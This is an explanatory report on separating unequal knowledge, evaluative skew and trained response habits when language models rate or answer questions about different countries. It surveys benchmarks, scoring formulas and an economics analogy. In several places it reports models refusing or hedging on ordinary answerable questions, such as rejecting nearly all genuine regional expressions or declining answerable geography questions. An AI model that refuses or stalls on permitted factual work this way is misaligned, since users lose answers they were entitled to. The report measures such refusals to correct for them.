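# Telling unequal knowledge from unequal judgment when AI models assess different countries

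## Why a model may rate two countries differently

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to write new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Qwen run on these models. People often ask them how honest a country's courts are, how free its press is, or which of two governments behaved worse in a border clash. The answers differ from country to country, and often they should, because countries differ. It is hard to tell which differences come from the model instead of the world, and then to work out where in the model they come from.

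*The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (2025) compared six models' ratings with the expert scores of the World Press Freedom Index. Five of the six leaned towards their developer's home country. The exception, the French model Mistral, rated France below both the experts' score and its own usual level. The ratings alone can't show whether the other five leaned that way because of national favouritism or differences in training. A Chinese model, for example, was probably trained on different texts about China than an American one, and its developer may also have trained it to handle questions about China in a particular way.

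### What each stage of training contributes

Developers build a model in two main stages. During pretraining, they feed it billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, which gives it a broad base of information, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). During post-training, they refine the resulting "base model" for use. One common method is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen datasets. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises those they don't.

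Most of what a model can recall about Chad or Finland comes from its pretraining text, which is very uneven across countries. In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) put 20.3 million questions to ChatGPT, each of which forced a choice between two places ("Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?"). They distinguish two ways that text can bias the answers. Availability bias comes from how much text exists about a place. English made up 93% of the training data of earlier GPT models, so a country whose people document it in another language, or mostly by word of mouth, leaves little trace in that data. Pattern bias comes from how the text portrays a place. If writers put "beautiful skyline" next to one city ten times as often as next to another, the model will tend to rank the first city higher for beauty, whatever the skylines look like. Pretraining can therefore leave a model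 short of facts about a country, and it can also give the model an opinion of the country that reflects how people write about it.

Post-training affects whether the model answers at all. About 16% of the country comparisons in the ChatGPT audit ended in a tie or a refusal. These were most common on insulting questions about people (stupidity, ugliness, laziness) and rarest on topics such as safety and political stability. Kerche and colleagues strongly suspect that human feedback is the cause, but they had no access to the model specifications that would prove it. The 16% also combines refusals with pairs where the model's choice changed when the order of the two names was reversed, which may only reflect indifference.

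Post-training may affect verdicts too, so a model's slant doesn't necessarily come from its pretraining text. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave seven base models and their post-trained versions short accounts of disputes between two countries and asked which side had acted more justifiably. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no significant preference for or against China, but the post-trained version favoured China at odds of roughly 18 to 1. All the models were small, and the test can't rule out that post-training only revealed an existing preference.

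### Three causes of a difference

A knowledge gap exists when a model has less information, or less accurate information, about one country than about another. For example, a model might give Denmark's infant mortality rate correctly but be off by a third on Chad's. The model has less accurate information about Chad, but it has not judged either country.

Evaluative skew means that a model judges the same facts more favorably or more harshly depending on the country they concern. For example, a model shows this skew if it describes one government as prudent and another as clinging to power when both postponed an election for a year after a flood and the two cases don't otherwise differ.

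A response policy is a trained habit about whether and how to answer, such as refusing, hedging or rejecting the premise of a question. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, asked GPT-4 simple factual questions of the form "What is your country's name?" It often replied that it was an AI and had no country, so it could not answer. That reply is not evidence that GPT-4 didn't know the name of Japan. Such a habit is easy to misread when it applies only to some countries, because a refusal on a knowledge test looks like ignorance and a hedged, middling score looks like a guess from a model that has little information.

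Researchers can counter response policies by forcing an answer, as the ChatGPT audit did with the instruction "You have to pick one." The audit acknowledges that a forced choice hides ambiguity and nuance. Forcing a choice also produces a verdict that an ordinary user might never have received.

Studies often don't separate unequal knowledge from unequal judgment. Kim and Kim say the distinction between bias in factual knowledge and bias in interpretation is underexplored, so they test factual and disputed questions separately.

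### An illustration in numbers

A small equation illustrates why the causes are easy to confuse, but it does not describe the inner workings of any real model.

rating = w × true value + (1 − w) × general expectation + s

The true value is the score a fair and fully informed judge would give. The general expectation is the score the model would give a country it had no information about. The weight w ranges from 0 to 1 and measures the model's knowledge of the country. The term s is evaluative skew, which is zero for an even-handed model. Response policy has no term because the equation assumes the model gives a straight answer.

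Suppose two countries, A and B, both deserve a 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the general expectation is 5.5. In the first case, the model has no skew but knows A well (w = 0.9) and B poorly (w = 0.4). A then gets 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 3.25, while B gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5.5 = 4.5. B scores 1.25 points higher than A even though both deserve the same score, so a reader would reasonably suspect favouritism.

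Now suppose that the model has good knowledge of both countries (w = 0.9) but is biased in B's favor (s = 1.25). A again gets 3.25, and B gets 3.25 + 1.25 = 4.5. These ratings are the same as before, so repeating the question would not help to tell the two explanations apart.

Supplying the full facts, which sets w to 1, does help. So does testing a pair of countries whose true value is high, say 8.

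| Test | A | B, if the model knows little about it | B, if the model favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value 3, from memory | 3.25 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| True value 3, full facts supplied | 3 | 3 | 4.25 |
| True value 8, from memory | 7.75 | 6.5 | 9 |
| True value 8, full facts supplied | 8 | 8 | 9.25 |

When the model is given the facts, the difference due to ignorance disappears and the difference due to skew stays at 1.25. If the true value is 8, ignorance lowers B's rating by 1.25 points relative to A's, whereas in the earlier case it raised B's rating by 1.25. This is because the error from limited knowledge equals (1 − w) × (general expectation − true value). The error raises ratings for countries below the general expectation of 5.5, lowers them for countries above it, and is zero for a country at 5.5. A constant skew shifts ratings in the same direction whatever the true value.

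This is also why an evaluator needs countries from the whole range of scores. In the press freedom comparison, the higher the experts scored a country, the lower the models rated it relative to the experts. Either a pull towards a general expectation or a harsher standard for freer countries would produce that pattern, so it is only a clue to the cause.

The equation makes at least two important simplifications. The first is that it gives every country the same general expectation, whereas a real model might fall back on what it expects of a region or an income group. If B's fallback is 2 instead of 5.5, a country that deserves an 8 gets 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, even without any skew. Some evidence suggests that real fallbacks are not neutral. According to Kerche and colleagues, Manvi and colleagues (2024) asked models about things like the attractiveness or intelligence of residents, and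 expected random answers because the models had no facts to draw on. The answers instead favoured richer places. If supplying the full facts removes an error of this kind, it still counts as a knowledge problem, even if an ugly stereotype lies behind it.

The equation also assumes that a model given the full facts will use them. If the model still relies on what it learned in training, the remaining difference is not all skew.

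### When the missing facts lean one way

The University of Oxford's announcement of the ChatGPT audit, *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026), reports as its main finding that richer, well-documented regions repeatedly rank favourably. Simply knowing less about other regions can't fully explain this pattern, because more documentation should move a rating closer to the truth, which may be lower. Documentation would raise a place's rating only if the place deserves a higher rating than the model expects of places in general, the documents describe it too favourably, or the model is skewed.

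Flattering documents create a selective gap, a knowledge gap in which mostly bad news or mostly good news is missing. If B's government jails reporters who write about its failures while its ministries publish cheerful reports in English, the model may have read a great deal about B, but the facts it has read point to a 4.5 when the full record would point to a 3. With w = 0.9 and no skew, B's rating is 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 4.6, against 3.25 for A. The opposite can happen to a country that foreign newspapers mention only when there is a war or a famine.

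Selective gaps are hard for evaluators to distinguish from skew because they push ratings in a consistent direction. If B has a true value of 8 and the same flattering lean of 1.5 points, its rating is 9.1 against A's 7.75. B is ahead by 1.35 points in both cases. Testing countries with high scores, which exposed ordinary ignorance, therefore produces the result one would expect from skew.

Supplying the facts still works if the record is complete, since a model that had that record and used it would rate B at 3 or at 8. A file compiled from the same favorable reports would leave out the same facts, and the remaining difference would look like skew.

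### The precedent in economics

Economists faced much the same problem in explaining why employers pay some groups less. *Discrimination*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Williams (2015), divides the theories into two classes. In taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker modelled in 1957, a prejudiced employer acts as if hiring someone from the disliked group cost the wage plus an extra amount, d, the money value of the dislike. In statistical discrimination, which dates to Edmund Phelps (1972) and Kenneth Arrow (1973), the employer dislikes nobody but can't observe a worker's productivity directly, so relies on what seems true of the worker's group.

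The standard formula for statistical discrimination comes from Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*. An employer sees a test score y and estimates the worker's skill as (1 − γ)α + γy, where α is the average of the worker's group and γ is the reliability of the test, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects real skill. This is the illustrative equation without s, with γ in place of w and α in place of the general expectation. Becker's d corresponds roughly to s, with the sign reversed.

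The change of sign is there too. Suppose two groups have the same average ability but the test is less reliable for one of them. Employers will then pay that group's low scorers more than equally low scorers from the other group, and its high scorers less. Average pay comes out equal, which is why Aigner and Cain denied that a model of this sort, Phelps's included, showed economic discrimination between groups at all. (They got a difference in average pay only by adding something, such as employers who dislike risk.)

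They also saw the problem with selective gaps. Their formula assumes that employers are right about group averages, on the grounds that competition punishes firms that keep getting them wrong. In a footnote, they observe that a persistent error in those beliefs would be "analytically equivalent" to a taste for discrimination. There is probably no comparable pressure to correct a language model's errors about a small country that few of its users know well.

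Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, tested the idea in that footnote with an experiment. Participants acting as employers saw 20 worker profiles and named the highest wage they would pay each worker for answering a set of questions. They offered Americans less than Indians, although the two groups had done equally well. Under the usual method, which compares offers with actual performance, the difference would have been attributed to dislike of Americans. But when asked what they believed, the employers said they expected Americans to do much worse. When shown the true averages, they shifted their offers in the direction the correction implied. Of the economics papers on discrimination from 1990 to 2018 that Bohren and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 7% allowed for mistaken beliefs in their analysis.

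This lesson applies fairly directly to language models. A mismatch between a model's ratings and a reference record, such as official statistics or recorded votes, shows that something is wrong, but it does not establish skew, because false beliefs can produce the same mismatch. The analogy is limited because Becker's employer really does dislike someone, whereas s is just the part of a rating that facts and expectations do not explain.

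### Two meanings of "unbiased"

So far an unbiased rating has meant one that matches the true value, but much of machine learning uses a different definition. In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) run five tests of models against United Nations Security Council records. They distinguish bias as a gap between the model's picture and the real world from bias as a gap between that picture and an ideal world.

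One example is a model that predicts less schooling for people from developing countries than for people from developed ones. If statistics confirm the gap, the model is unbiased by the standard of fidelity to the real world, which allows the correct answer to differ by country. It is still biased by the standard of equal treatment, which requires the same answer for every country and counts the real inequality as a departure from the ideal.

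Research on gender and race mostly uses a standard of equal treatment, under which changing the gender in a prompt should not change the predicted occupation. Choi and colleagues use fidelity for countries instead. They argue that states have a weaker moral claim to equal treatment than people do, and that it would be unrealistic to assume all countries behave alike.

The two standards, fidelity and equal treatment, can conflict. If one country deserves a 3 and another an 8, fidelity requires a difference of five points and equal treatment requires none. A model that knew nothing about any country (w = 0 throughout) would give every country 5.5. Its ratings would be equal but useless, and each improvement in its knowledge would make them less equal.

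Fidelity to a country's real record also has problems. Someone has to decide what that record is, and Choi and colleagues concede that even diplomatic experts differ substantially in how they assess countries. A statement that is accurate about a country can also be unfair to a person from that country, which is the concern behind the schooling example.

Which standard to use seems to depend on the question. Fidelity is the right standard for "How free is the press in this country?" If a prompt sets out everything relevant about an event and asks whether the government acted justifiably, the two standards agree, because identical facts deserve identical verdicts, and evaluative skew violates both. Cases in between are harder. Suppose a prompt states only that the police in some country held a journalist overnight for questioning. The model may use that country's record to guess whether the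 questioning was a pretext under fidelity, but not under equal treatment. An evaluator who changes the country's name and gets a different answer has therefore found bias by the standard of equal treatment but possibly good sense by the standard of fidelity, and needs to decide before testing which standard applies.

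## Testing what models know about each country

The weight w in the illustrative equation stands for how much a model knows about a country. Evaluators cannot measure w directly, so they estimate it by asking factual questions with known answers and comparing the model's accuracy across countries. Several choices in the design of these tests can produce a gap in scores that has little to do with knowledge, or hide a real gap in knowledge.

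### Building the test

The evaluator first needs facts that exist for every country, and a reference record to check the answers against. Official statistics are the obvious choice because every country has a population and an unemployment rate, so the evaluator can ask the same question about Chad and Finland. Events, laws and famous people are harder to use because someone has to pick a different set for each country, and some sets may lead to more difficult questions than others.

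Civil service exam scores can be a very poor measure of how much a model knows about different countries. In *EuraGovExam* (2026), which uses real exam questions, Gemini-3-Pro scored 96.1% on Taiwan's exams and 31.3% on Japan's. Japan is rich and heavily documented, so it's hard to believe that the model knows that much less about it. The exams probably differ in difficulty, and some may have been harder to read because the models saw each question only as an image.

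Trivia can mislead in the other direction. According to *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), the model Velvet-14B got 66% of its questions about Africa right but only 59% of those about Europe. Perhaps quiz writers ask about famous facts for Africa and more obscure ones for Europe. If so, the scores reflect the writers' choice of questions more than the model's knowledge.

The questions should also be closed-book, meaning the model answers from memory, without documents or search. With search, the test would mostly measure what is on the web and how well the model finds it.

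Next comes the scoring. For numerical answers, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, used this formula:

error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the official figure. The error is 0 for a perfect answer and can't exceed 1. If the true figure is 60 and the model answers 40, the error is 20/60, or 0.33. An answer ten times too high or ten times too low gets 0.9. Dividing by the larger number lets evaluators average errors on populations in the millions with errors on unemployment rates below 10%.

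However, the formula turns the same absolute difference into a larger error when the figures are small. Suppose a rich country emits 8 tonnes of CO2 per person and the model answers 8.2. The error is 0.02. If a poor country emits 0.1 tonnes and the model answers 0.3, the model is also off by 0.2 tonnes, but the error is 0.67. Poor countries have more of these very small figures, so the formula itself can create part of the gap in error between rich and poor countries.

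A model can also score well on a country without knowing anything about it. Nearly everyone in Europe has electricity, so a model that answered "100%" for every country would score well on Europe and badly on Chad. In the equation, its general expectation happens to match the rich countries.

### Refusals and dates

Evaluators need to count refusals separately, because the way refusals are scored can change the gap between two countries. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions about each country. For country A, the model gives 80 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and refuses 10 times. For country B, it gives 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and refuses 50 times. If the evaluator drops the refusals, A scores 89% and B 80%, a gap of 9 points. If the evaluator counts them as errors, A scores 80% and B 40%, a gap of 40 points.

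Neither way of counting is right in general, because a refusal can come from ignorance or from a response policy. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) gives an example from a test of regional vocabulary. When Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted an expression as genuine, it was right 86% of the time, but it accepted only 1.5% of the expressions it should have. As a result, it scored zero for 15 countries. Most of this effect probably comes from extreme caution, so the zeros don't show that the model knows no vocabulary from those countries.

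Models also refuse to answer when they have documents to work from. *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a benchmark of geographical questions, tested models with retrieval, which lets a model search for and read documents before it answers. Gemini-3-Flash declined 33.9% of a set of answerable questions, and Qwen3.5-27B declined 13.6%.

Some audits mostly measure how often a model refuses to answer. *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (2026) found that Llama-3 8B, a small older model, gave a factual response to only 11.4% of queries, and that it refused more often when asked about countries in Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, and the island states of Oceania. But the audit didn't check whether the factual responses were correct, so it shows where the model refuses most often, which may or may not be where it knows least.

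Finally, the evaluator should leave out events that happened after the model's training data ends, because the model could not have learned about them. Including them can skew comparisons between countries, since question sets are often newer for some countries than for others. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025), a set of questions about news events, draws 78% of its questions about the Democratic Republic of Congo from 2023 to 2025, against 15% of those about Mexico. A model whose training data ended in 2023 would look worse on Congo for that reason alone.

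### National statistics

Moayeri and colleagues ran the best-known early test of this kind. They took 11 statistics from the World Bank, including maternal mortality, women's share of parliamentary seats and the percentage of land used for farming. Data were available for about 200 countries per statistic, which gave 2,225 questions. They put these to 20 models released in 2023, among them GPT-4, Gemini and Llama-2. Each prompt included a worked example about Switzerland and told the model to reply with a number only. They counted the average of the last three years of data as the correct answer.

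The average error was 0.316 for North America, 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa. It was 0.346 for high-income countries and 0.480 for low-income ones. The 15 countries with the highest errors were all low-income, and their errors were nearly three times as large as those of the 15 countries with the lowest errors, which were all high-income.

Any way of dividing countries into groups will produce some difference between the best and the worst group. To allow for this, Moayeri and colleagues also divided the countries at random ten times and measured the difference each time. For nearly all models, the gaps between the real groups were far larger than those between the random ones. High-income countries had the lowest error for 95% of the models, and low-income countries had the highest for 90%.

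The pipeline found a usable number in 88.9% of the replies and dropped the rest, including refusals. If models refused more often for countries they knew little about, the true gap in knowledge is larger than the reported one. The side effect of the error formula instead makes the reported gap larger than the true one, since CO2 emissions were one of the statistics that contributed most to the gaps. This effect probably can't explain the whole gap, because almost every statistic showed a regional gap well above the random baseline.

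The reason for the gap is not obvious. The World Bank publishes the same table for Chad as for Switzerland, and its data is probably in the training text of many models. The 650 replies that mentioned the World Bank were no more accurate than the others (the average error was 0.465). Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that the availability of training data plays a large role. This could be true despite the World Bank's even coverage if a model can recall a figure reliably only after training on many mentions of it, in news stories, school essays and encyclopedia entries.

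They also asked each question five times and measured how much the answers varied. For population, models varied most on the countries they got most wrong (a correlation of 0.75), but for output per worker there was no relationship. Variation between repeated answers is therefore a simple warning sign of limited knowledge that requires no reference record, but it misses cases where a model gives the same wrong number every time.

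One model in the set, from the company Cohere, came in versions with and without retrieval. Retrieval cut its average error from 0.416 to 0.231 and its gap between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02. The result comes from only one model, but it suggests that the income gap came mostly from differences in recall.

### News events

A model could know a country's statistics but not know about its last coup. Almeida and colleagues tested knowledge of events. They collected the news articles cited on Wikipedia pages that list notable events in a given country and year, and had the model DeepSeek-V3 write questions from them. Nine models answered the resulting 17,370 English questions, which covered events in 22 countries and the world as a whole from 2015 to April 2025.

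Models scored at least 20 percentage points lower on 12 of the countries than on the United States, and the largest gap was 41 points. When Almeida and colleagues kept only events before 2023, which all nine models could have seen in training, nine countries still trailed by 20 points or more and the largest gap was 40. Training dates therefore explain some, but not most, of the difference between countries. But they matter a great deal when comparing models. GPT-4.1 led GPT-4o by 14 points on the full set and by 2 points on the older events.

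On those older events, average accuracy rose with the size of a country's economy. Its rank correlation with GDP was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical orderings, but its correlation with population was only 0.15. Moayeri and colleagues found that neither GDP nor population was closely related to error, and that output per worker was more closely related. The two studies cover different countries and calculate their correlations differently, so they don't necessarily conflict. It's also plausible that the world's press reports more on events in large economies, while official statistics are quoted more for countries whose people are rich.

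DeepSeek-V3 also judged whether each answer matched the expected one. To check its judgments, the researchers graded 200 answers by hand. DeepSeek-V3 disagreed with the human on 11.5% of them and was stricter overall, accepting 53.0% of the answers while the human accepted 58.5%. That is good enough for overall scores. Comparing countries also requires the judge to be equally strict about all of them, for example when a model spells an Ethiopian name in an unexpected way. The 200 answers were spread over 23 regions, and about nine per region is too few to tell whether it is.

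Some of the country scores are also imprecise. The set has only about 31 English questions on Congo from before 2023, so the score of a single model that got half of them right would have a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points either way. The questions also differ from country to country. A yearly page about Congo may list more or fewer obscure events than a page about the United States, which would shift the scores.

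### Has the gap narrowed?

Newer models know more, but every recent test still finds a gap of some kind.

*MultiGlobeQA* adjusted for the mix of question types and found that every model answered questions about high-income regions more accurately from memory. The advantage ranged from 1.0 points for Qwen3.5-35B to 5.8 for Gemini-3-Flash. These gaps are much smaller than the ones for news events, but they aren't evidence of improvement because geographical questions are a different kind of test.

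*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models with questions whose answers are lists, such as which films won a particular South African award between 2017 and 2022. Human annotators wrote 9,045 of these questions from Wikipedia tables. The models consistently did best on the Americas and Europe and worst on Africa and Asia. The best model without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4, scored only 36.5% overall on a measure that penalises both missing and invented items.

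The ranking of continents is weaker evidence than it looks. About 78% of the questions concern the United States. By the dataset's country counts, roughly 120 of about 180 South American questions are about Brazil, and Egypt and South Africa account for about 240 of about 285 African ones, while Nigeria has three. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also point out that all the questions are in English, while facts about many countries appear mainly in local languages, so the gaps reflect how well a region is covered in English as well as what models know about it.

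Most of the failures were failures of memory. Given the Wikipedia page that contained the answer, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 34.6% to 84.7%, and the much smaller Gemma 4 31B rose from 16.0% to 80.5%. A model that lacked the skill to compile a list would not have improved so much.

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the recent tests, contains more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions from exams and licensing tests in 86 countries and 91 languages. To address the problem of language, it includes an English translation of every question. A model that fails a question in Twi but passes it in English has the fact and struggles with the language, while a model that fails both versions is more likely to lack the fact.

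They also sorted the questions by whether the facts are widely documented, such as major historical events, or appear mostly in local sources, such as local dishes or minor historical figures. All the models did worse on the second kind. The test includes several generations of models, so it at least partly shows whether the difference is shrinking. The scores below are for questions in the original language.

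| Model | Widely documented facts (%) | Locally held facts (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.4 | 45.3 | 20.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.5 | 46.9 | 21.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.0 | 57.0 | 23.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3 | 67.0 | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1 | 72.5 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4 | 75.2 | 11.2 |

Both scores rose by 10 points or more from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, two models of similar size from the same developer, and the difference between the scores grew slightly. The difference is smaller in the leading commercial models, so it may be narrowing somewhat among the best models, but this comparison is less controlled because their sizes are not public.

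The table compares kinds of fact. To compare countries, Romanou and colleagues looked at questions on which 23 models, taken together, did no better than guessing in either language. About 13.6% of the questions about regional facts were of this kind. For a few countries the share exceeded 30%, and among countries with many questions it was highest for Ghana and Nigeria.

This is probably the best current evidence that models lack whole areas of knowledge about particular countries, but it has two weaknesses. First, most of the 23 models are fairly small and have downloadable weights, so GPT-5.5 may well know some facts that the group as a whole does not. Second, GPT-5.5 produced the translations, and people did not fully check them. If it mistranslated a question written in Dagbani, one of Ghana's languages, the models could fail both versions even if they knew the fact.

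Models' knowledge has grown everywhere but remains uneven. Nobody can yet quantify the change since 2023, because that would require asking the same questions about the same countries and scoring the answers in the same way.

### Looking inside the model

All of these tests depend on the model's answers, and therefore on whether it answers at all. An older line of work, representation probing, avoids this by examining the model's internal activity.

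Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2022), in *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*, studied three small models of the time, including GPT-2. For each country, they fed a model 100 news sentences that mentioned the country and 300 that did not, then looked for the internal units whose activity best distinguished the two groups. They treated two countries, such as Peru and Bolivia, as close together if their units overlapped heavily.

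The resulting map was recognisable, with clusters of Latin American, African and European countries, and another of Australia, New Zealand and Canada. But the text the models wrote mentioned countries unevenly. About 11.5% of all the people, places and organisations in it belonged to the United States, one of 246 countries and territories.

Probing can therefore show that a model has organised information about a country that rarely appears in its output, but not that the information is correct. A model may associate Peru with Bolivia and still lack information about how independent Peru's courts are.

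### When the question names no country

Leaving the country out of a question is another way to see what a model falls back on. *GEOMLAMA* (Yin, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) gave 11 early multilingual models sentences to complete about the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya, such as one about the usual colour of a wedding dress in traditional Kenyan weddings. When the sentence named the country, most models were right 30 to 40% of the time, only modestly better than guessing.

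Yin and colleagues then removed the country from the questions and checked whose customs the answers matched. Most models' answers matched Indian customs best, and they did not match American customs well. English also wasn't the best language for getting facts about the United States from the models. Yin and colleagues suggest that this is because people seldom write down what everyone around them already knows. In English Wikipedia, "rice" and "staple food" occurred together 1,040 times, but "bread" and "staple food" only 33 times. A country can be prominent in the training text while its everyday habits go unmentioned. The test covers only 16 topics, though, so a handful of cases like this could have decided the result.

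Four years later, *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design and found very different results. It asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages without naming a country. The questions covered facts such as the emergency phone number, the legal drinking age and the first president. Bilingual annotators recorded the correct answer for each of 49 places where people speak those languages.

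They measure global bias as the share of questions on which the model's response includes the American answer, minus the share on which that answer is locally correct. The subtraction is needed because some countries have the same answer as the United States. The drinking age recorded for Indonesia, for example, is also 21. If the American answer is locally correct on 10 of the 44 questions and the model gives it on 21, the global bias is 21/44 − 10/44 = 0.25. The average over all models and the 11 languages other than English was 0.24, with models ranging from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

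The regional bias score compares countries that share a language. It divides a country's share of the matches in the model's responses by its share of the matches in the answer key. If Bolivia accounts for 5% of the matches in the Spanish answer key but 4% of those in the responses, its score is 0.8. A score above 1 means that the model over-represents the country's answers. In Spanish, the models over-represented Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. Scores tended to rise with population, by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase.

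The breakdown of the American answers is the most useful result for separating what a model knows from how it uses that knowledge. In 6.5% of responses, the American answer completely replaced the local one, which might reflect ignorance. In 17.5%, the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one, so it plainly had the local fact. A test that marked those responses wrong would have recorded a knowledge gap that didn't exist.

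It's debatable how much of that 17.5% should be called bias. In one example, a user asked in Korean for "my" international phone code. The model replied that it depended on the location and listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan. That seems sensible when the user's location is unknown. But the United States regularly appeared as the extra example, which looks less neutral.

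Post-training seems to increase this tendency. When Mor-Lan and colleagues compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions, the trained versions listed more possible answers and had a higher global bias, and the two increases were strongly correlated (0.95). This may partly explain the contrast with the 2022 result, since those early models had no such training. Subject matter probably plays a part too. Global bias was only 0.07 for questions on leisure and culture, which are closer to wedding dresses and staple foods, and much higher for questions about government and infrastructure.

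Someone who asks a model to rate a country names that country, so Mor-Lan and colleagues' repeat of their questions with the country stated is the closer comparison. Among models that got more than 70% of these questions right, the more accurate ones gave the American answer in a larger share of their errors. These shares are rough because the models made few errors, but they suggest that a strong default can persist even when the question names the country.

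### From thin knowledge to a rating

Together, these tests show fairly well where models know little, at least for broad groups of countries. An evaluator who finds an odd rating for Chad has good reason to suspect ignorance, and much less reason if the odd rating is for Germany, but the tests can't confirm that ignorance caused the rating.

These tests are hard to use partly because they measure the wrong facts. A model's error about Chad's farmland is weak evidence of whether its training data covered Chad's judges. An evaluator studying press freedom ratings would do better to ask the model how many journalists are in prison, who owns the main broadcaster and what is in the libel law.

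Standard scoring also ignores the direction of the error. If unemployment is 8%, a model that answers 4% and a model that answers 16% both get an error of 0.5, although the first answer makes the country look better and the second makes it look worse. An average of absolute errors therefore hides a selective gap. Keeping the sign would help reveal it. So would comparing a model's recall of a government's successes with its recall of its scandals, provided the two sets of events were equally well reported elsewhere.

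Even a perfect knowledge test would not show why a model gave a country a particular rating. The countries that models know least about are mostly poor, so plotting ratings against knowledge scores won't distinguish a low expectation of poor countries from evaluative skew against them. Comparing countries that have similar incomes and true scores, but that models know different amounts about, would be somewhat better. Stronger evidence requires changing what the model knows about a country and seeing whether the rating changes.

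## Checking model ratings against outside records

To check a model's ratings, which knowledge tests don't cover, an evaluator can ask it to rate many countries, compare each rating with a reference record of what the country is like or has done, and treat the difference as error. The pattern of errors across countries can help distinguish ignorance from skewed judgment, which the average error can't do.

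In the illustrative equation, a rating's error is the shift towards the general expectation that limited knowledge causes, plus any skew. If the model knows roughly as much about one country as another, and an evaluator plots each country's error against its true value, the points fall along a straight line. Limited knowledge makes the line slope downwards. A harsher standard for all countries lowers the line, and a more lenient one raises it. If the model favours one country, that country's point lies above the line.

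The slope of the line is −(1 − w), so it gives an estimate of w. But the height of the line depends on both the general expectation and s, so a model with a low opinion of countries in general looks the same as one that judges all of them harshly. A country off the line is a better sign of unequal judgment, although a selective gap or unusually thin knowledge of that country could also put it there.

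### Ratings of places

In an early study of this kind, *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) gave five models the coordinates, address and surroundings of places around the world and asked them to rate each place from 0.0 to 9.9 on various topics. Some topics, such as population density and infant mortality, had official data to compare against, and the ratings matched that data fairly well. For infant mortality, the rank correlation with the data ranged from 0.68 for Llama 2 to 0.83 for GPT-4 Turbo.

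The remaining errors clustered by region. The models rated places in Africa and India too low for population density, places in South and Southeast Asia too low for infant mortality, and poorer regions too high for how built-up they are. Much of this looks like a pull towards the middle of the scale, since India is densely populated and poorer regions have fewer buildings. The errors don't consistently make poor places look better or worse than they are. However, the models could state the populations of these areas when asked for them, so at least some of the errors came from failing to use a known fact in a rating.

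Manvi and colleagues also asked about the likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic of residents. These topics have no reference record. They decided that an unbiased model would give every place the same rating, answer at random or refuse, and they measured departures from that ideal with a bias score:

bias score = ρ × MAD × a²

Here ρ is the rank correlation between the ratings and infant survival, which stands in for living standards. MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and a is the share of questions the model answered. For example, a model with ρ = 0.6, MAD = 1 and a = 0.8 scores 0.6 × 1 × 0.8² = 0.38. Averaged over the five topics, Gemini Pro scored 0.54, GPT-4 Turbo 0.10 and Llama 2 0.09.

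The score depends on how often a model answers as well as on its judgments. If the model in the example answered half as often, its score would fall from 0.38 to 0.10, even if its opinions hadn't changed. A model can also have a preference and still score low. GPT-4 Turbo's morality ratings had a correlation of only 0.10 with infant survival. But when Manvi and colleagues averaged the possible first digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, the correlation rose to 0.55. The model gave most places the same number, but its probabilities still ordered them by wealth.

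A deeper problem is that attractiveness has no true value, so there is no error to plot. Equal ratings are a sensible moral ideal, but unequal ratings are consistent with both a crude stereotype that fills in for missing knowledge and a harsher standard for poor places.

### Ratings by experts

Model ratings of democracy and press freedom are harder to check than ratings of population density, but easier to check than ratings of attractiveness. Neither has an official measurement, but expert panels score both for most countries.

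*The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* asked six models the 117 questions of the press freedom survey about each of 180 countries and converted the answers to a score out of 100. All six models' scores were too low on average, by 5.6 points for DeepSeek and 16.8 for ChatGPT. The study also fitted a line to each model's errors, leaving out the models' home countries, and every line sloped downwards.

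If a model had no skew, its general expectation would have to be the expert score at which its line crosses zero. That score is about 31 for Falcon, a model from the United Arab Emirates, and about 25 for DeepSeek, which are both low but possible. For ChatGPT it is −31, which is off the scale, so a pull towards a general expectation can't be the whole explanation. ChatGPT must also be harsher than the experts towards countries in general, or the conversion from answers to scores must be wrong. A conversion error is a real possibility because the index's publisher doesn't disclose its scores for individual questions.

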